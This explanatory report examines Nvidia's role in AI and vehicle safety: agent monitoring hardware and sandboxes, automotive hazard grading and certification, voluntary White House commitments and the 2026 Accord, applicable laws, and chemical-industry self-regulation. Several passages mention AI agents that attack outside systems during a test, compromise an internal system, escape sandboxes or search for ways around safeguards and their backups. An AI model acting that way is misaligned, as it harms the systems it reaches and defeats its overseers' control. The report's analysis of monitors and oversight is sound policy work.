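The easiest way for a company to get the full design is to buy a complete Nvidia system. Even existing Nvidia customers would often need new equipment, because every server Nvidia sold before 2026 predates the BlueField-4. A small firm that runs an agent on an ordinary office computer is unlikely to buy a data center processor to monitor it.

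Other companies could offer something similar. Amazon has for years used separate cards in its cloud servers to handle networking and keep customers' workloads separate, and it could in principle add a monitor for agents to them. If several suppliers did this, a regulator could require out-of-band enforcement without forcing anyone to buy from Nvidia. At present such a requirement would favor Nvidia, which has a product ready to sell.

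Monitoring also uses computing power. Nvidia announced on December 1 that CrowdStrike, Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and other security companies had run their models for classifying and governing agents up to 20 times faster on its new Groq 3 LPX system. A customer might therefore buy Nvidia hardware to run its agents and more of it to supervise them. This doesn't make the supervision less useful, but the prospect of extra sales helps explain why Nvidia can afford to give OpenShell away.

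### What analysts made of it

Zeus Kerravala, a technology industry analyst, gave the launch one of its warmest receptions. He wrote that few people had thought of Nvidia as a security company and that the platform should change that. He had long urged the company to be more vocal about its role, and he liked that it had put security at the center of its AI strategy and treated it as an engineering problem to rethink. His main caution was that an attacker may target the safeguard itself, as the 2025 flaw in Nvidia's container software showed. Sentry carries the same risk, because a flaw in the DPU's software could expose the one part of the system that the agent is not supposed to reach.

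Wheatley notes that few companies have more invested in the success of AI agents than Nvidia. He also calls OpenShell's environment "watertight," which is too generous, since a critical sandbox escape flaw had been disclosed the month before. Mascellino, covering the launch, cites a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that agents can have broad access to systems and act so quickly that unexpected behavior becomes harder to detect. The warning supports the case for an automatic monitor, because a person reading logs the next morning could not have kept up with 700 agents.

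### Who holds the switch

Sentry's quarantine resembles the remote kill switch that Nvidia opposed in 2025, because both let someone stop an AI system from outside it. Sentry is more precise, because it can isolate one agent while other work on the server continues, whereas disabling a chip stops everything on it. But the main difference is who controls each mechanism. If a hospital controls its own quarantine, there is no need for a master key that a thief or a foreign government could use to shut down hospitals everywhere. The risk of such a key was Nvidia's strongest objection to a mandated switch. The hospital can also choose not to use the quarantine, just as OpenAI let its test continue in June, and that choice may harm people outside the organization. A government switch could protect those people even when the operator refused to act, but it would bring back the risk of a stolen key.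 A law could avoid much of that risk by leaving control with the operator and requiring the operator to use the quarantine in specified circumstances.

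## Cars and robots: safeguards built to outside standards

The customer who runs an AI agent decides how strict its safeguards are. Carmakers have less freedom, because standards bodies define how to grade hazards and governments can keep unsafe cars off the road or require repairs. Nvidia also sells safety technology under these rules. In March 2025 it introduced Halos, which it describes as a system that combines its automotive chips and software with its research on driverless-car safety. It extended Halos to robots in June 2026. Nvidia's automotive business brought in $1.7 billion of the company's $130.5 billion in revenue in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025.

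### How engineers grade a hazard

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with dangerous malfunctions. ISO 26262, the main international standard for cars, defines it as "the absence of unreasonable risk" from such malfunctions, as Burke notes in *Safe Travels*. Engineers start with a hazard analysis, in which they list how each function could fail and in which driving situations the failure could hurt someone. They then write a safety goal for each hazard and give it an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. The grade depends on three ratings:

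- Severity runs from S1, for light or moderate injuries, to S3, for injuries that are likely to kill.
- Exposure runs from E1, for very rare situations, to E4, for those that make up more than 10 percent of driving time.
- Controllability runs from C1, where at least 99 percent of drivers could avoid the harm, to C3, where fewer than 90 percent could.

The standard uses a table to combine the three ratings, but adding them gives the same result. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below that, ordinary quality control is enough.

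Take automatic emergency braking, which stops a car when its sensors detect an obstacle. Suppose a fault could make it brake fully on a clear highway at 120 kilometers per hour. The car behind might hit it at a speed that kills (S3), highway driving is common (E4), and many following drivers could not react in time (C3):

3 + 4 + 3 = 10, or ASIL D

If the engineers limit how hard and how long the function can brake, more than 90 percent of following drivers might be able to avoid a crash. Controllability then improves to C2, and the grade falls to C.

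The function could also fail to brake for a line of stopped cars. A crash could again be fatal (S3), and a team might rate the situation E3. An attentive driver would almost always brake in time (C1), so the sum is 7 and the grade is A. With no driver in the car, controllability worsens to C3 and the same fault is graded C. These ratings are illustrative, and two competent teams could differ by a step, though both would be rating the same three quantities.

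### Redundant processors and safe states

A higher grade requires stricter development and more reliable hardware. For ASIL D, the standard's usual target is fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours of operation. Engineers can divide an ASIL D goal between two independent parts that each meet ASIL B, provided the whole system still meets the hardware target. If one part fails, the other can detect the fault or take over.

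Nvidia's IGX Thor, the computer in its robot system, has a "safety island" on the same chip as the main processors. According to Nvidia, the island has its own power, clocks and connections, so it can keep working when the main processors fail. Sentry, the hardware monitor for AI agents, is based on a similar idea, but no standard specifies how reliable Sentry has to be.

A monitor also needs a safe state to put the machine in. If heavy rain blinds a car's sensors, the system can hand control to a human driver, but a driverless car has to keep operating until it can stop somewhere safe.

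A robot's traditional safe state is to stop whenever a person comes near. That works for a factory arm in a cage, but a humanoid robot that did this would hardly get anything done. 杨, in *英伟达发布Halos软件，加速人形机器人商业化安全认证*, quotes the chief technology officer of Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, as saying that a robot too weak to hurt anyone could not do useful work.

Nvidia's main example is an autonomous forklift that loads trailers. Its onboard sensors register the trailer walls as obstacles, which slows it to a crawl. Halos therefore adds cameras in the warehouse. When the forklift is inside the trailer and the cameras detect no one in the loading area, software on the safety island mutes the forklift's own safety system so the forklift can work at full speed. The software turns that system back on if a worker enters or if a separate monitor detects that the camera images no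 longer resemble the training data, for example because steam has covered a lens.

Nvidia's conclusion that safety and productivity "are no longer in tension" is too optimistic. The monitor can detect a fogged lens, but the cameras might miss a worker in an image that looks normal, and the forklift's own safety system would then be muted. TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company, has inspected the safety concept, which is not the same as certifying a forklift in use.

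### Errors without a malfunction

A neural network can fail to detect a pedestrian even when every chip and line of code works as designed. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers this kind of hazard. It requires developers to show that such errors are rare enough, which is mainly a statistical problem.

Topan, Anand and colleagues, in *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, put typical targets for driverless cars at no more than one fatality in 10 million to 100 million hours of driving. That is roughly ten times better than human drivers. If a car fails on average once in *N* hours, its chance of driving *T* hours without a failure is about e^(−*T*/*N*). To be 95 percent confident that the car meets the target, the developer needs enough failure-free driving to bring that chance down to 5 percent:

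e^(−*T*/*N*) = 0.05, so *T* ≈ 3*N*

Showing that a system meets a target of one failure in 20,000 hours therefore takes 60,000 hours of driving without a failure. A target of one in 100 million hours requires 300 million hours, or 34 years for a fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night. Nvidia makes up the missing hours with simulation. It replays real drives in the simulator and measures how far the results differ from what happened on the road.

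Topan and colleagues give one failure in 10,000 hours as an example target for needless emergency braking at high speed. That is 10,000 times the rate ASIL D allows for dangerous hardware failures. The comparison is rough, because the target is only illustrative and many false alarms cause no crash. But it suggests that perception, the part of the car most like an AI agent, is a bigger safety problem than the hardware.

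Average safety figures can also hide risks to particular groups. Topan and colleagues cite the safety researcher Philip Koopman's example of a car that is safer than human drivers overall but whose accidents mostly involve pedestrians in high-visibility vests. Regulators might reasonably refuse to allow such a car.

### What Nvidia's certificates cover

Nvidia's best-documented certificates come from TÜV Rheinland and TÜV SÜD, another German inspection company. Manufacturers hire such companies to assess their products and processes.

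| Item | Assessor | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| DriveOS 6.0, the car's operating system | TÜV SÜD | Conforms to ASIL D |
| Nvidia's core development processes | TÜV SÜD | Comply with ASIL D |
| Nvidia's cybersecurity engineering process | TÜV SÜD | Certified to ISO 21434 |
| Orin, a processor for cars | TÜV SÜD | Meets ASIL D for design errors and ASIL B for random faults |
| Orin's circuit board, and the board and processor together | TÜV SÜD | Concept meets ASIL D |
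| DRIVE AV, Nvidia's driving software | TÜV Rheinland | Assessed against UN safety requirements for complex electronics |
| Nvidia's Level 4 system, which drives without human backup in set conditions | TÜV Rheinland | Safety planning and testing strategy assessed |

These are substantial achievements, and the operating system's ASIL D certificate is a step up from an earlier version's ASIL B. But most of the achievements concern components and processes. The Level 4 assessment covers how Nvidia plans to show that the system is safe, which the company still has to do.

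Nvidia also says that Halos Core, the successor to DriveOS, complies with ASIL D, but its announcement does not name a certifier. Self Driving Cars 360 republished the announcement as *For Robotaxis, Safety Must Be Built In, Not Bolted On*.

### Nvidia's own inspection laboratory

Since January 2025 Nvidia has also run an accredited laboratory that inspects other companies' products. A robot maker can ask the laboratory to check that Halos is built into its robot correctly. The laboratory issues a report and a certificate, which the robot maker takes to an outside body such as TÜV SÜD for final certification. That body doesn't have to assess Nvidia's components again, which saves time and money. Nvidia says the laboratory has 43 member companies.

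ANSI's *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* (2026) presents the accreditation as proof of the laboratory's competence and impartiality. However, ANAB's *Certificate of Accreditation* (2025) classifies the laboratory as a "Type C (second party)" body, a category for inspectors with a stake in the products they inspect. These inspectors must keep inspection separate from their other work, but they are not independent third parties. The laboratory inspects by reviewing documents. In most fields, it uses Nvidia's own requirements, which Nvidia bases on international standards. 杨 reports that Nvidia's engineers also help robot makers adjust their designs where necessary.

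This arrangement helps find mistakes early, since Nvidia knows its own chips best. But it is weak as outside oversight, and the final certifier has to make up for that. TÜV Rheinland is one of the final certifiers, but Potter reports in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* that it also helped Nvidia develop the evaluation methods for Halos Safe, a system for collecting safety evidence. TÜV Rheinland may keep the two jobs apart, but an assessor is less likely to find fault with a method it helped design.

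The laboratory also gives companies a reason to build on Nvidia's hardware. Liang (2026), in *Halos signals Nvidia's bid to make safety certification the robotics gateway*, interprets Halos as an attempt to make certification the way into the robot market. A robot maker that switched to another supplier's chips could no longer use Nvidia's earlier assessments and would have to pay for new ones.

Nvidia also helps write the standards. It says it is the convenor for IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard that underlies much of robot safety. A convenor leads the experts who draft revisions. National standards bodies vote on those revisions, so Nvidia cannot set the rules alone. Companies with practical experience usually take part in this work, but they can steer a standard toward what they already sell.

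### Approval in Europe and recalls in the United States

European countries require type approval, so a government authority such as Germany's KBA must approve a vehicle model before anyone can sell it. Testing organizations examine the vehicle and its documents, and the authority makes the decision. Nvidia's laboratory can contribute evidence on UN rules for steering, braking, cybersecurity and automated lane keeping, but it cannot grant approval. Potter reports that Bolt, a ride-hailing company, plans to use at least 25,000 self-driving cars with Nvidia's technology in Europe. Bolt will begin collecting data in Madrid in 2027 if regulators agree.

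In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards and can sell them without prior approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can then test cars, investigate defects and order recalls. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it within five working days and repair the cars for free. This applies to suppliers too. If a defective Nvidia computer were in cars from several manufacturers, Nvidia and each carmaker would have to report it.

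Federal standards barely cover how well a car must drive itself. In its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), NHTSA asked for comments on how to "objectively define, assess, and manage" that performance. In 2026 it was asking for comments on interim guidance for exempting commercial automated vehicles from existing rules. American oversight of driverless cars therefore depends heavily on what regulators do after an accident.

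Regulators acted against Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, after a crash in San Francisco in October 2023. A car struck a woman and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her too. The robotaxi stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over to reach its safe state. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, which took its robotaxis off the state's roads, and in November the company recalled 950 cars to change the software. NHTSA later fined Cruise $1.5 million for withholding information from its reports on the crash.

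### What Nvidia asked of vehicle regulators

Nvidia has taken a much friendlier tone with vehicle regulators than with those who restrict its chip sales. In June 2017 Csongor, who ran Nvidia's automotive business, told a Senate committee that "new regulations are necessary" for self-driving cars (Csongor, *NVIDIA Testimony*, 2017). He asked for one set of rules for all states, arguing that a patchwork would slow development and testing. The next year Ned Finkle, who would attack the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025, offered the committee Nvidia's expertise for drafting legislation in a statement that requested no particular rule (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 115-652*).

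Both statements are old, and neither shows whether Nvidia would accept a rule that reduced its sales. Csongor's request for uniform rules closely resembles Huang's later complaint about state AI laws, but Csongor also asked for new regulation, which Huang rejected at Dreamforce.

Part of the explanation may be that vehicle law regulates a use of AI, a kind of regulation that Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, also accepted in 2023. Vehicle safety rules also serve Nvidia's interests, because a carmaker that needs approval will pay for certified parts, which creates customers for Halos, whereas export controls take customers away from Nvidia. The legal duties also fall mostly on the carmaker.

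### What AI agents lack

No agreed scale exists for grading hazards from AI agents. Engineers can rate a car crash by the injuries it causes, but they have no common way to compare a deleted database with a break-in at another company. Exposure is also hard to measure, because one agent can take ten actions in an hour and another can take thousands. Controllability would often be poor, since many agents act faster than a person can intervene.

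There is also much less accident data for agents than for cars. Police have recorded road crashes for decades, and since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. Developers can turn these reports into test scenarios, and researchers can calculate crash rates per mile driven. California's 2025 law requires AI developers to report serious incidents, but no one publishes a measure of how much work agents do that is comparable to miles driven. Even for the attack on Hugging Face, published counts of the agents involved differed widely.

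More data would not solve everything. Failure rates measured on the road are useful because tomorrow's traffic will mostly resemble today's, and two processors protect a car because they are unlikely to fail at random at the same moment. But an agent that searches for a way around its limits can look for flaws in both a safeguard and its backup, and other agents can copy any method that works. Car engineers also have to consider hackers, but they do not normally expect the car itself to try to disable its safeguards.

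The gap between cars and AI models on recalls is mainly legal. A developer can replace a model on its own servers overnight, far faster than a carmaker can repair a million cars, though it cannot retrieve a model that people have already downloaded. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. American law gives no federal agency a comparable power, although the AI Kill Switch Act would create a related one.

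A recall would not have covered the system that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing it. Vehicle law can also apply to tests. California requires a permit to test driverless cars on public roads, and after its accident, Cruise could not put its driverless cars back on those roads without the state's approval. OpenAI meant its test to stay isolated, like a car on a closed track, which needs no permit. But OpenAI could resume testing without a regulator's consent even after its agents had compromised one of its internal systems.

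## Promises to the White House in 2023 and 2026

No American law requires an AI developer to get a permit before a risky test. The White House has relied mostly on voluntary commitments, public promises with no legal penalty of their own. Nvidia made such commitments to the Biden administration in September 2023 and to the Trump administration in September 2026.

### The eight commitments of 2023

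Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made the first commitments in July 2023. Nvidia and seven others joined on September 12, the day Dally testified in the Senate.

The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) lists eight promises. The companies agreed to have both their own staff and outside experts red-team their models, which means deliberately trying to make them misbehave. The testers would look especially at weapons, cyberattacks, the use of tools and a model's ability to copy itself. The companies would also limit which employees could access unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, reward outsiders who reported flaws, and publish the safety tests and known limitations of each major new model.

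The watermarking promise was fairly specific. Companies would mark AI-generated sound and images with an identifier of the model or service that made them, and provide a tool for checking it. Other promises were much looser. Companies would "work toward" sharing information about risks and "commit generally" to empowering their safety teams. The document set no deadlines, required no minimum amount of testing, and gave no one the job of checking whether companies complied.

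The September promises about particular models applied to Nvidia only when a model was more powerful overall than the company's own best existing one, so a smaller model with a dangerous specialty could fall outside them. The July signatories had accepted a test that covered only models more powerful than the industry's best, such as GPT-4. Nvidia would probably have owed very little under that test. The commitments also concerned AI models and systems that a company developed itself, and did not cover the chips that Nvidia sold to others.

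### Nvidia's score

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators. It scored the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024, using what each had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 363 of 480, or about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. Nvidia met 15 of the 30 indicators, or 50 percent.

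| Commitment | Nvidia's points | Average of all 16 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 2 of 3 | 35% |
| Sharing information on risks | 1 of 4 | 53% |
| Protecting model weights | 0 of 3 | 23% |
| Rewarding outside reports of flaws | 0 of 2 | 34% |
| Watermarking | 4 of 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 6 of 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 1 of 4 | 55% |
| Using AI for major social problems | 1 of 3 | 35% |

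Nvidia got all four watermarking points by default because its flagship model at the time, Nemotron-4-340B, produced only text. Excluding those points, its score is 11 of 26, or 42 percent.

Three more points are based on work that Nvidia did before it signed. It released NeMo Guardrails in April 2023, described its internal red team in June, and took part in a public red-teaming contest in August. These points show that Nvidia did some of what it promised, but not that the promise changed its behavior. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report within about six months what they did to meet each commitment, partly so that others can see any such change.

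Nvidia did best on public reporting, where only Anthropic scored higher. It had published the model's abilities, limitations and results under adversarial testing. It missed the seventh point because its safety evaluations did not cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The zeros are harder to interpret because a zero means that the researchers found insufficient public evidence, and the companies had promised to publish such evidence only under the reporting commitment. A company may have good reasons to keep its security measures private. Nvidia had also released Nemotron-4-340B's weights for anyone to download, so after June 2024 they no longer needed protection from theft. The promise still mattered for unreleased models, but Nvidia disclosed only that it sold security services to customers and did not make clear whether it used them itself.

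Public evidence can also make a company look better than it is. On a yes-or-no indicator, a company gets the same point for a week of testing as for six months. Wang and colleagues gave Meta a point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Small scoring decisions can change the averages too. The average for protecting model weights is 17 percent in the researchers' abstract, not 23, and the difference comes entirely from Palantir, which gets full marks in their table because it does not develop frontier models.

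### Nvidia's own risk framework

Nvidia later joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 other companies had made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories promised to publish how they would assess severe risks from their models. Nvidia had done so by March 2025, in a short document called *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*.

Under this framework, Nvidia rates each model's risk from 1 to 5 according to what the model can do, what it is for and how independently it acts. Nvidia examines models with higher ratings more closely. For the most capable models, it considers the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. If a model shows frontier abilities before release, Nvidia will at first let only essential staff access its weights. It also plans to restrict customers from retraining such models without safeguards in its own customization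 software.

The framework covers the weapons risks that Wang and colleagues found missing from Nvidia's published tests. But Nvidia releases most Nemotron models openly, and the restrictions lose most of their effect once a model is released. Anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model with other software and remove its tendency to refuse. The decision to release therefore matters most, and Nvidia bases it on its own rating.

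### The Accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, the day after Nvidia released the Open Agent Safety Platform, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the document has two pages, one of them for signatures. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

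- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

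Huang signed for Nvidia, alongside leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which own a large share of the world's AI computing power, did not sign.

Huang signed the Accord. *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026) cites a Politico report that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta drafted the Accord and Huang also helped win the AI laboratories' support for it. The Accord is voluntary, which fits Huang's view that AI needed outside auditors but no new laws. At the White House lunch where the executives agreed to sign, Huang and others questioned Amodei about his public warnings, and Amodei answered that it was important to be honest.

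The Accord contains no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. A signatory could still get into legal trouble for lying about its compliance, since American law forbids companies to deceive consumers or investors. Falsely announcing that it had hired an auditor would be legally risky, but hiring an undemanding auditor probably would not be.

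In October the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work and told the laboratories to report incidents. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated," according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

The Accord had no deadlines, but the task force agreed on some with the six companies, and the White House published them on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

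These dates make the promises much easier to check than those of 2023. Anyone can ask Nvidia on January 1 who its auditor is. But the promises set no deadline for finishing the audits, and companies have to hire auditors a month before the standards are due. Each company also writes its own standards, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company met very low standards.

Nvidia already has some of the structure, in its new chief compliance officer post and its board committee on national security and export controls. But the board created that committee with chip sales in mind, and the Accord calls for one that oversees model safety.

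### What an auditor would examine at Nvidia

At Anthropic, an auditor would look at how the company trains, tests and releases its Claude models. The nearest equivalent at Nvidia is Nemotron. The auditor could ask for the latest release's risk rating, the test results behind the rating and the name of whoever approved it, and could ask whether a bad result had ever delayed a release. The auditor could also look at how Nvidia's own engineers use AI agents, and whether the company's copies of OpenShell block violations or only log them.

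The four layers concern frontier models and the companies that train and deploy them. They leave out most of Nvidia's influence on AI safety, which comes from the products other companies rely on. An audit of those products would check how long Nvidia took to fix the serious OpenShell flaw it disclosed in August, how many customers installed the fix, whether the default settings protect a customer who never changes them, and whether Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds on a busy server. Nvidia could omit these checks and still keep its promise.

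Accountants have dealt with a similar problem in cloud computing. A cloud company's customers cannot all inspect its data centers, so it hires an auditor to examine its security and shares the report with them. These SOC 2 reports often list what customers must do for the controls to work, such as removing the accounts of employees who leave. A report on OpenShell could similarly confirm that the runtime enforces file rules correctly if the customer's version of Linux supports them and the customer has chosen the strict setting. A regulator could then use those conditions to inspect the customer. The report would not show how any particular hospital had configured its agents.

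The value of an audit also depends on who performs it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors and sees a giant loophole in the Accord. Her company sells accredited AI assessments and would gain if the government required accreditation, but her question is fair. As Mascellino summarizes it, the Accord requires auditors to be independent but lets the companies decide their qualifications, methods and access. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which may eventually settle these questions.

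Under the Accord, auditors report to the board committee, and the published deadlines include no requirement for companies to release the findings. Wang and colleagues identified the same fault in the 2023 commitments. They also criticized the White House for having companies with very different businesses make the same promises. Under the Accord, a chip supplier again makes the same promises as an AI laboratory.

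### Laws that already bind Nvidia as a developer

Some binding rules do apply to companies that develop AI models. Whether they reach Nvidia depends largely on how much computation it uses in training. A common estimate multiplies a model's parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data, and then by six. Nemotron-4-340B has 340 billion parameters, and Nvidia trained it on 9 trillion tokens:

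6 × (340 × 10⁹) × (9 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations

| Rules | Main threshold | Nemotron-4-340B | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | About 10²³ operations | Above | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10²⁵ operations | Above | The same |
| California's frontier AI law | 10²⁶ operations; main duties also require revenue over $500 million | Below | $1 million per violation |
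| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations and revenue over $500 million | Below | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU AI Act is the law that most clearly applies to Nvidia. Any company that offers a general-purpose model in the European Union must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It must also document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, unless the model is openly licensed.

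The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and that exemption no longer applies to it. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate and secure the model, reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. Nemotron-4-340B exceeds this threshold by the estimate above. But Nvidia released it before the duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to bring such older models into compliance.

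Newer Nemotron models may not cross the European threshold, because they are more efficient. Nvidia announced Nemotron 3 Ultra in December 2025 as a model with about 500 billion parameters, of which it uses at most 50 billion for any one token. If Nvidia trained it on 25 trillion tokens, as it did the smallest model in that family, training would take an estimated 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations, three-quarters of the threshold. Nvidia easily meets the revenue test in the California and New York laws, but by the same estimate it would have to train the model on more than 330 trillion tokens to reach their computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

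Companies can show that they comply with the European rules by following a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. The Commission's first list of signatories, from that August, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but not Nvidia. Signing is optional, but a company that does not sign must show another way that it meets the same legal duties.

The European rules have already had some effect on reporting. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* notes that OpenAI disclosed the July attack on Hugging Face to the European AI Office. It contrasts this with assessments that American state laws may be poorly suited to such events. For example, most of the incidents that California's law requires developers to report involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the Hugging Face attack caused none of these.

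California's maximum fine of $1 million is a little more than Nvidia takes in every minute, while a fine of 3 percent of Nvidia's annual revenue would be several billion dollars.

None of these laws requires Nvidia to make OpenShell or Sentry safe for the companies that use them to contain other developers' models. The rules for AI models treat Nvidia as a fairly small developer, and being the industry's main supplier does not count toward any of the thresholds.

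### A first step toward law, or a replacement for it

The people who negotiated the Accord disagree about its purpose. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start," according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated the matter as settled and praised the companies for "accepting responsibility."

The 2026 text allows for either view. It says that turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington is considering giving the agreement legal force. The 2023 document was firmer about regulation. Its signatories intended their promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial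 Intelligence Companies* (2023) called them "an important bridge to government action."

Seven weeks after Nvidia signed the voluntary commitments, Biden issued an executive order that required developers to report their safety tests to the government if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The commitments were supposed to prepare for such a rule, and they remained in place after Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Congress had passed no law to replace the order.

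The Accord could be better preparation for legislation in one respect. If six of the largest companies hire auditors, write standards and hold board reviews, legislators will be able to see what these measures cost and which ones work. Companies that already pay for an audit also have less reason to resist a law that makes their competitors pay for one. The Accord goes further on audits than California's law, which requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors but doesn't require them to hire any.

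So far, more evidence supports the other view. The president who obtained the promises has pushed back on calls for new safety rules and ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House's (2026) proposed National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence was still not in force in July. Huang, who helped gather support for the Accord, had just argued that new laws were unnecessary. Legislators who want to delay the AI Kill Switch Act can now point to six signatures and a set of deadlines.

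Congress could also write the Accord into federal law and, in the same bill, bar the states from going further. Huang said in 2025 that a single federal regulation would be the wisest course, so Nvidia might well support such a bill. The law would be binding but could be weaker than the state rules it displaced. Its strength would depend largely on whether it set a common standard for the audits and required the findings to be made public, or left both to the companies as the Accord does.

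## Self-regulation in the chemical and nuclear industries

Under the 2026 Accord, companies write their own safety standards and hire auditors to check them. American nuclear and chemical companies began regulating themselves in similar ways after disasters in 1979 and 1984, respectively. According to most assessments, the nuclear program made plants safer. The main studies of the chemical program found that its members cut pollution no faster than other companies, and perhaps more slowly.

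### Responsible Care

In December 1984, toxic gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public made little distinction between chemical companies, so the whole industry's reputation suffered. The share of Americans with a favorable view of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. At the end of the 1980s, its American trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, required all its members to adopt Responsible Care, a program that had begun in Canada.

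Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes covered what companies should work on but not how much they had to achieve. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), note that a company could satisfy the pollution code by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The association could expel a member that ignored the codes, but had never done so.

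Supporters thought peer pressure would be enough. Executives met regularly, so those with clean plants could embarrass or help those with dirty ones. Skeptics expected some companies to join for the reputation and change little. Membership might even protect such companies by making them look like the careful ones. Antitrust law also limited how severely the association could punish members, since they were competitors.

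### Whether members cut pollution faster

King and Lenox tested these predictions with the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size would normally emit in each year and branch of the industry. By their main measure, a company improved if its plants' emissions fell relative to those of similar plants.

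The companies in the program started out dirtier than others in the same branch. In one statistical model, they also improved more slowly than non-members. A second model, which compared each company with itself over time, showed no significant effect. But that result relied only on companies that joined or left after 1990, and there were few of them, as membership grew from 130 companies to 160.

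Over the same decade, the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Lenox attributed this progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, identified two problems with the earlier work. First, King and Lenox had estimated the size of plants in earlier years using output data that plants reported inconsistently. A plant whose output had fallen by 20 percent might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80. Second, companies chose whether to join. A company might have joined because it was struggling to reduce pollution and wanted help, in which case its slow progress would be a cause of its membership rather than a result.

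To separate the two, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for reasons for a company to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. For example, if local pressure forced Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care would cost Dow less because it would already have to do some of the work. Membership would also cover Dow's Louisiana plant, but the pressure in New Jersey would not itself change that plant's emissions. If plants like the one in Louisiana become cleaner when their owners have such reasons to join, the program is probably the cause.

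The final results, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with equivalent plants outside the program. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 percent a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of typical reductions. The method assumes that Dow does not use what it learns at a New Jersey plant to clean up a Louisiana plant. If it does, the Louisiana plant would get cleaner for reasons unrelated to Responsible Care. That would make the program look better than it was, so this weakness is unlikely to explain the higher pollution among members.

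The program did better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), a companion study of 2,963 plants, found that membership made accidents less likely. A plausible reason is that companies had more to gain from following the safety advice than the pollution advice, because an explosion destroys a company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people.

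### What outside certification added

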